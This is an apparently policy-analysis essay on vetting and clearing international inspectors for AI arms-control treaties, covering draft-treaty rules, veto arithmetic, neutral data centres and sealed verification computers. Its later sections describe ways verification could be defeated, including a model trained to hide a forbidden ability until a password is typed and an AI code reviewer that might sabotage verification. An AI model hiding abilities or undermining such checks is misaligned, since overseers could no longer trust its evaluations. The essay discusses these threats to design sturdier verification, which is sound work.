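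The experts may not work for an AI developer, and they must sign a declaration of confidentiality and follow the EU's rules on classified information. The Commission can take security concerns into account when it assigns work. If panel members want a company's confidential information for one of their own tasks, the EU's AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to the data. Otherwise, it shows the information only to the members who asked. The Commission also publishes every expert's name and curriculum vitae, which helps the public judge their independence but would also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach.

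The AI Act does not cover secret government AI, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore demand the code of a company's chatbot but not of an army's targeting system.

The newest outsiders are the auditors promised under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised four layers of control, the third of which is an independent external auditor or evaluator. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes these layers but mentions no rule on the auditors' nationality or clearance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who may do the work or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from a strict definition, but she is right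 that the accord lacks one. The published terms do not prevent a company from hiring a foreign firm.

The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Being hired would not give an audit firm access to classified work. The firm would need its own clearance, and under the contractors' regulation, an American firm under foreign control can't get one until it has satisfied the government that its foreign owners can't get access to classified information.

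The American government's own testers can go further. The Commerce Department has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most advanced models. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

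Under that order, benchmarking of models' cyberattack abilities is classified. Some of the people who built a model may not learn how it scored if they lack a clearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. There is good reason for the secrecy, since the tests could reveal to an enemy which attacks the government can detect. But even a model anyone can buy may have classified test results. A treaty that limited dangerous abilities would probably need those results, and a foreign inspector could not see them unless the government decided to release them.

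Military uses of AI are even harder for foreign inspectors to get access to. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. If the American government doesn't want its own civilian regulators overseeing these programs, it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

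### Inspectors from allied countries

A legal route exists for inspectors from a close ally. The United States could, for example, decide to share certain facts about a classified AI program with Britain, and Britain could send inspectors it had cleared. The two governments have shared nuclear weapons information this way for decades, and that information is at least as sensitive.

Such an inspection would be easiest to arrange between allies, who need it least. The United States has little fear that Britain will secretly break an AI agreement, and China would be unlikely to accept a British inspector's word that the United States was complying. Allied inspections could still be useful as practice, much as the UK–Norway trials let two friendly countries work out how to check a warhead without sharing its design.

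Allies might also need access because they are developing AI jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models at highly secure sites. It also proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor national rules. A British engineer on the joint project would need continuing access to its secrets, which ordinary clearance agreements are designed to provide. Those agreements would not work for the agency's inspectors, who would come from many more countries and visit only occasionally.

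### Inspectors from rival countries

A security clearance makes little sense for an inspector employed by a rival government. The clearance investigation is meant to establish that a person will be loyal to the state whose secrets she sees, but China would send an inspector to the United States because she was loyal to China. If an American investigation found that she would put American interests first, China would have good reason to recall her.

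A Chinese inspector's promise of secrecy would mean little, since her job is to report to her government. The host therefore has to assume that Beijing will learn whatever it shows her.

That doesn't rule out inspecting classified programs, but the host must decide whether it can tolerate the inspector's government knowing a particular fact, rather than whether it can trust the inspector. The United States and Russia made this decision for each missile base under New START. They told each other how many warheads a missile carried but kept the design of the warheads secret.

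A similar division might be possible for some AI limits. Suppose a treaty capped the number of calculations used to train any model, including military ones. The host could decide that a classified program's total was releasable but its purpose, code and data were not. An information barrier could then report only whether the total was under the cap. Officials would still have to authorise the release of that answer, because having a machine report a fact about a classified program does not make the fact releasable.

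This fails if the treaty bans a training method. The inspector would need to know which method the program had used, and a method can be short enough for the inspector to memorize. No government is likely to reveal its method to its main rival just to prove that it had complied.

### International staff

An inspector who works for an international body has promised not to report to her government, so a host can reasonably show her more than it would show that government. But clearance and disclosure rules mostly depend on her nationality. Under the American rule on limited access, a foreigner may see only what the United States would release to her country.

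Suppose the United States would release a test result to only half of the countries that supply an agency's inspectors. If the agency picked six inspectors at random, each from a different country, the chance that all six could see the result would be about 1 in 64. The agency could instead pick its team only from approved countries, but then the host's disclosure list would work as a nationality veto, even if the treaty didn't include one.

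The NRC's approach avoids this by treating the inspector as a representative of the IAEA and not of her country. The host then has to trust the whole organisation, including its computers and every colleague who might read the file. This was acceptable for a limited amount of information about civil nuclear plants. If an AI agency had both American and Chinese staff, each government would worry about what the other's citizens could read at headquarters. The agency could restrict files to the people who need them, as the OPCW does, but the hosts would be relying on those restrictions to protect secrets worth much more than a chemical company's recipe.

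### Who should do the vetting?

If inspectors did need to see classified information, someone would have to investigate their backgrounds first. Their home states could do this, as NATO members do for their own nationals. A home state already has its inspectors' police, tax and employment records, so the check would be quick and the host would not have to investigate abroad. But the host would then depend on another government's judgement.

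Relying on another country's vetting failed badly in the case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and German refugee who had become a British citizen. He joined the American atomic bomb project as part of a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was reliable. He passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Britain was an ally that had made an honest mistake, but a rival might certify an inspector because she was a capable spy.

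The host could do the vetting itself. It knows which secrets are at risk and which foreign intelligence services to worry about, but it can't easily check the background of someone who has lived abroad. Under Executive Order 12968, a U.S. agency may give a foreigner limited access only if it can adequately investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. For a Chinese engineer who has always lived in Beijing, that would require help from the Chinese government, which the investigators would distrust.

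Host vetting would also expose the inspector. On the American questionnaire, she would have to report relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and her answers would help anyone who wanted to recruit or blackmail her. The host might not keep the file safe. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. A state that sent its best AI specialists would have good reason to forbid them to fill in the form.

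An investigation can also take months, whereas a state has 30 days to refuse a chemical weapons inspector. A host could keep an inspector out without rejecting her by prolonging the investigation, and the inspectorate would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

The remaining option is for a joint body to clear inspectors. The EU does something similar for its own classified information. A member state's security authority investigates the person, and the EU institution that employs them then decides whether to authorise access. This lets the Commission employ people from 27 countries without each country vetting all of them. The system depends on governments sharing a standard and broadly trusting each other's police files, which the United States and China do not.

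Rivals could still set up a joint panel to vet a pool of inspectors once, before any inspection, so that nobody could object to them at the last minute. Each additional government with a veto could shrink the pool. If each rejected 30% of candidates independently, 49 out of 100 would remain with two governments and about 17 with five. In practice, governments would often object to the same people, so more would remain, but a panel with many vetoes could easily run out of specialists. Governments would also be reluctant to show the other members secret evidence behind an objection.

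The panel might have more success with a small permanent group of inspectors from countries that both rivals could accept. Members could agree to stay out of government and AI companies for several years after leaving, which would make what they remembered less valuable. But several years away from a fast-moving field could end a specialist's career in it, so the inspectorate would probably have to match her industry salary both during the inspections and for those years afterward.

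## How would the treaty rules work for AI inspectors?

Rules about where inspectors may walk and what they may carry would transfer to AI sites with few changes if inspectors only counted chips, because they would learn little else. The host's power to reject inspectors would need tighter limits, since few people have the skills for the job. Limits on notebooks and cameras would fail if an inspector had to read code, because she could memorize a short training method.

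The measures governments have discussed so far are much more limited than inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Researchers have gone further and drafted a treaty.

### A draft treaty's rules for inspectors

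The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to delay superintelligent AI until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's proposal to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach the training limit.

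Article X covers challenge inspections:

- Any member may request one, but an Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China.
- The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. The treaty's technical body keeps lists of approved people.
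- A state faces at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council changes the number.
- Inspectors must protect the host's secrets and tell the council only what bears on the agreement.

MIRI modelled its proposal on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made large changes. The convention gives a host country up to 108 hours to let the team in, and its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Under the proposal's consensus rule, the United States or China could block any inspection of itself.

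*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another MIRI version, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but only one vote each. This rule is better for catching violations, but the two leading AI powers might refuse to join under it. Its writers say they are not policymakers and offer the draft as an illustration.

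Either version needs a state willing to request an inspection, and by mid-2026 none had done so under the chemical treaty, according to Scher's paper on research bans. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states hold back when a violator has a powerful patron, and they want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. But automatic triggers could quickly use up a cap of 20. If monitors watched 3,000 sites in one country and 1% set off a false alarm each year, false alarms alone would send inspectors to 30 sites a year.

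### The cost of a double veto

Suppose the treaty body has 12 specialists, and the host and the accuser each reject 40% of them independently. The number left is

12 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.3

so about four people could go. To end up with 12, the body would have to start with about 33.

However, rivals might not choose independently. The host and the accuser would each tend to reject people they thought were close to the other. If they never rejected the same person, 80% of the specialists would be excluded and only two or three would remain.

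The remaining inspectors may also lack a necessary skill. If four of the 12 specialize in chips, four in networks and four in model training, the independent vetoes have about a 17% chance of removing all four experts in a given field, and about a 42% chance of doing so in at least one of the three.

Article X sets no deadline for approving an inspector and requires no grounds for refusal. It does not say whether a host may withdraw its approval after the council has ordered an inspection. The annotated version treats the agency's silence for 30 days as approval of a training run, but has no such default for inspectors. The older treaties contain rules that would fill these gaps. The AI treaty could give each government 30 days to object to a proposed inspector, count silence as consent, and bar the removal of inspectors once an inspection has been announced. It could also require a state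 to accept a replacement in the same field before withdrawing its acceptance of a specialist.

### Nationality

The chemical treaty bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team. In an AI treaty, this rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people whenever the United States and China accused each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They counted 2,708 contributors at three American and three Chinese developers, then allowed for others that publish too little for a count. Many of these researchers are citizens of other countries, so the rule would exclude fewer of them than their employers' locations suggest.

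Under MIRI's proposal, by contrast, the United States and China would themselves supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Each country would also interview the other's researchers, whose home state could oversee the interviews. This would give each country evidence it can trust, but would also let it put its own people inside the other's laboratories.

A host could instead vary what each inspector sees. American companies have long used technology control plans to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology, according to Just Security. Under a similar plan for inspectors, a Chinese citizen might count the chips while a Swiss colleague tested the model, though the separation would fail if the two shared what they learned.

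### Hiring inspectors, and where they work next

An inspectorate that loses most of its candidates to vetoes needs a large pool, which it would struggle to pay for. Senior engineers in frontier AI earn several times as much as IAEA and OPCW inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control has usually recruited from fields with less competition from private employers.

The European Union already has this problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the office's staff had moved to Britain's AI Security Institute within a year. The office therefore competes for staff with other public bodies as well as with companies.

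The OPCW loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years, and the Uppsala researchers advise an AI inspectorate to learn from that. They estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Seven years would cover three to 14 cycles, so an engineer hired from a leading company would be out of date well before her term ended unless she kept up with research. Shorter terms would keep the inspectorate's knowledge more current but send more people who had seen secrets back to the job market.

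Harack and colleagues suggest that people who have examined secret code or models might have to stay out of government and important AI companies for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, they might live and work for years at isolated sites that the host had checked. The researchers consider this unworkable in most situations and would reserve it for a dispute that could otherwise end an important agreement. To make the restrictions more bearable, an inspector could examine the most sensitive material early in her term, then work on less sensitive material until they ended.

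A two-year ban might be long enough for many technical secrets to lose their value, if the field moves as fast as the Uppsala estimate suggests. It would be expensive, though. An inspectorate with 30 specialists who each served four years would lose seven or eight a year. If it paid each of them for two years after leaving, it would be supporting about 15 former inspectors at a time, which would increase its payroll by half. The ban would also cover only jobs, so a government that had sent an inspector to learn secrets could still ask her for them.

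### Visits, escorts and the first 24 hours

Under New START's limits, up to ten inspectors would have about a day, which is enough to sample a large data centre but not to check all of it. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to check each server. Five pairs would take 208 hours to check them all. They could check 100 servers at random in 100 minutes, and if 3% of the site's servers were fake, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one fake.

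Harack and colleagues also think frequent full inspections are infeasible, because there are already millions of AI chips. They would use inspectors to confirm the hardware at the start, recheck parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random checks that have to be done in person. They expect the host to lose few secrets this way, because an inspector using only her own senses would see the building's layout, the equipment and the connections, which she came to examine.

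Inspectors on a short visit can learn little about what the chips did last month. MIRI's proposal therefore requires continuous checks at every declared cluster, which could include resident inspectors, cameras and power meters. Under the proposal, the host must switch off chips if the technical body can't tell whether they are doing forbidden work. Continuous checks resemble the monitoring at Votkinsk more than a New START visit, except that the Votkinsk monitors stayed outside the factory. A yearly quota of visits doesn't protect the host when inspectors live on site, so the host would have to rely on capping their number and fixing their routes.

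Escorts could keep inspectors to those routes much as they did at missile bases. Inspectors at chemical plants rely on the host's staff to operate the equipment, but they could not do so at a data centre. An employee who typed the commands would also control what appeared on the screen, and could display a convincing log from a computer unconnected to the servers. Inspectors would need the right to choose a server and get a signed response directly from the chip.

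The 24 hours before access are a greater problem. New START required a host to stop moving missiles within an hour after inspectors chose a site, and Article X lets officials search vehicles at the gate. Neither measure would secure data, because a fast connection can carry dozens of copies of a large model in 24 hours and an operator can delete a log in seconds.

A freeze on data could use what cryptographers call a commitment. The host runs each log through a formula that produces a short string of characters, and hands over only the string. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the string, but if the host later changes even one digit of the log, the two no longer match. A host that handed over these strings every day could not rewrite last month's records undetected after hearing that inspectors were coming, although it could still have written false logs to begin with.

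Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military clusters, and use more automated checks there. They acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other members may find the exception unfair. The exception would also make these sites the obvious place for a cheating government to put a forbidden project, so the automated checks there would have to be better than anywhere else.

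### A neutral data centre

A test of an AI model needs powerful modern chips that neither side can fully examine. Harack and colleagues propose to deal with this partly by changing where the test happens. Two rivals would build a data centre in a third country, verify its hardware together and guard it together, so that nothing normally entered or left unless both agreed. A test might go like this:

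1. The host sends an encrypted copy of its model or training records, with a commitment showing that the copy matches the one it declared.
2. The inspecting side sends its tests, also encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the code that will run, although some of the test questions may stay hidden.
4. The chips run the tests in a protected mode, known as confidential computing, that is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading the data.
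5. Both sides receive the agreed result, such as pass or fail, and nothing else.

Recent AI chips have a confidential mode, but someone with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat it. Neither rival would therefore want the test to run in the other's building. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory if anyone tried to seize it.

The researchers think construction could start now, but they warn that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. A building that held the best models of two great powers would also be a target for other intelligence services. And a government might rather admit an inspector at home than send a classified military model abroad. The idea seems much better suited to commercial models, at least at first.

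### Automated checks and the people behind them

Software can inspect without retaining secrets, because its operators can verifiably wipe the computer's memory afterwards. Scher's proposed AI code reviewer would screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It might report only that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, but a rival would still learn from that report that the company had discovered something.

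People would still have to deal with unclear cases. Harack and colleagues suggest that, if the host agreed, a human assessor could examine parts of the material inside the neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgment to indicate compliance or non-compliance. The controlled room has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine their source code in such rooms.

The amount of secret code the assessors read would depend heavily on how often the AI reviewer raised false alarms. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code each day and the reviewer wrongly flags one in a thousand. Assessors would then read ten innocent changes a day, or 3,650 a year, and might see more of the company's methods than a visiting inspector ever would. Making the reviewer less sensitive would protect more secrets but let more violations through.

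### Who checks the checker?

The inspecting side can use its tests to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The result could show an enemy how to hide its vehicles. The host can protect itself by reading each test first and refusing the suspicious ones, but then it can also train its model to pass. If the tests stay secret from the host, someone else has to check them, and both governments have to trust that person or program.

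The researchers do not claim to have solved this. They suggest letting neutral states examine the tests. They also suggest having several groups separately write tests for the same property, then comparing the results and looking more closely at any test whose result differs from the others.

A host could also cheat on a test that is run honestly, by training a model to hide a forbidden ability until someone types a password. Ordinary questions would not reveal the ability. Inspectors might find it by reading the training code, but that code is what the host most wants to protect.

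AI reviewers raise the same doubts. Somebody could trick the reviewer, and Scher warns that it might itself try to sabotage verification and that inspectors would struggle to prove it had run every time it should. Each side would also want to know who had trained it. The two sides could each supply a reviewer and treat a warning from either as a reason to investigate. If one reviewer missed 20% of violations and the other missed 5%, both would miss only 1%, assuming they fail independently. That assumption is doubtful for models trained on much the same text. Two reviewers would also produce more false alarms than one.

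Even a trustworthy inspector needs a standard to apply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors could compare physical measurements with objective standards. There is no comparable test for whether a model will cause harm, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for a ban on dangerous abilities, but much less so for a limit on chips or the size of training runs.

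### Letting inspectors see almost everything

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes starting "whole-lab inspection" without waiting for any of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware and read the companies' messages, code and computing records, but could not change anything.

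They accept that trade secrets would leak, but think this would do little harm, because employees already move between companies and a determined state can already steal research through hackers or insiders. With such broad access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules that would be very hard to check automatically, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves.

The proposal is technically the most practical of those discussed here, and it does not require anyone to trust a sealed machine. Its weakest part is the claim about how much secrecy would be lost, which rests on general reasoning about espionage without an estimate of how much rivals have already stolen. An inspector who can search a whole company's files has far more than a spy who gets one engineer's. Access to internal messages could also reveal weaknesses in a company's security and so help someone steal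 its model weights. Finally, the proposal is about companies, and a government that tolerated such access at a commercial laboratory could still refuse it at an intelligence agency.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight, technical proofs and verification infrastructure as complementary, and stresses that they are at different stages of maturity. This suggests that states could begin with human inspectors at commercial sites, where leaks are more tolerable, and extend inspection to classified sites as machine verification improves.

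### Notes and reports

The practice of signing a joint report before the team leaves would transfer easily to AI inspections. For chip inspections, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the report include the chips checked and their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action. None of this reveals what the chips were computing. If inspectors tested a model, they could record the tests and the scores, but the two sides might never agree on what the scores meant.

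The host could care more about who later reads the inspectors' report than about what it says. In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the inspectors filter what goes to the council, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, including inspection results. An inspected third country, such as France, would have to assume that both powers would read everything. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closer to IAEA and OPCW practice. The agency it proposes keeps details of declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and agency staff see training data only under supervision, with a log of who had access.

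### One visit to a classified cluster

Suppose a host has declared a classified cluster of 4,000 H100 chips and says that it only runs existing models. A rival suspects that it has trained a forbidden one. At half their maximum speed, the chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about six days, so the inspectors need records from well before the past week. An inspection that combined the rules above might go as follows:

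1. Months earlier, the treaty body proposes 33 specialists. The two governments each reject 40%, and 12 remain. Neither government can remove anyone after an inspection is announced.
2. At 9 a.m. on Monday the council approves the inspection by majority vote, and the treaty body names six people from the list. The host must now leave servers and cables where they are. Because it has handed over commitments to its logs every day, it can't alter the old ones unnoticed.
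3. Overnight the host switches off screens, covers labels that name secret projects and removes unrelated papers. Officials search vehicles leaving the site.
4. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday the team is at the door. The inspectors leave their phones and watches outside, and the escorts check the approved instruments. The inspectors compare the escorts' identity documents with a list the host sent in advance.
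5. The team counts 500 servers and tests 60 at random by asking their chips for a signed reply. If 25 of the 500 were dummies standing in for servers that had gone elsewhere, the team would have a 96% chance of testing at least one.
6. The inspectors trace the cables to see whether the chips are in small groups with slow connections between them, as the host declared.
7. A sealed computer that both sides have examined reads 90 days of logs, checks them against the commitments and adds up the calculations in each job. It shows a green light if every job was below the limit and a red one if any was above it. A third light means that it can't classify a job.
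8. The third light comes on for two jobs. The host authorises one assessor from a neutral country to read the code for those jobs in a closed room, without taking notes. She answers yes or no for each, and must then stay out of government and AI companies for two years.
9. The team leader and the chief escort sign two copies of the report. It gives the number of servers, the serial numbers tested, the lights, the assessor's two answers and any request the host refused. It doesn't name the agency that uses the cluster or explain what the cluster is for.

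Inspectors could carry out much of this visit with existing technology. Ansari classifies physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, but cites a judgment that audits designed to detect active deception are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The sealed computer in the seventh step is the part most exposed to deception, because the host wrote the logs it reads. Inspectors could test the logs by rerunning some of the work, but that would require the classified code and weights.

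If the green light had come on and the logs had not been falsified, the rival would know that the host had not trained a forbidden model on this cluster in the past 90 days. The host might still have trained one in another building, and the rival would have used one of the year's 20 inspections.
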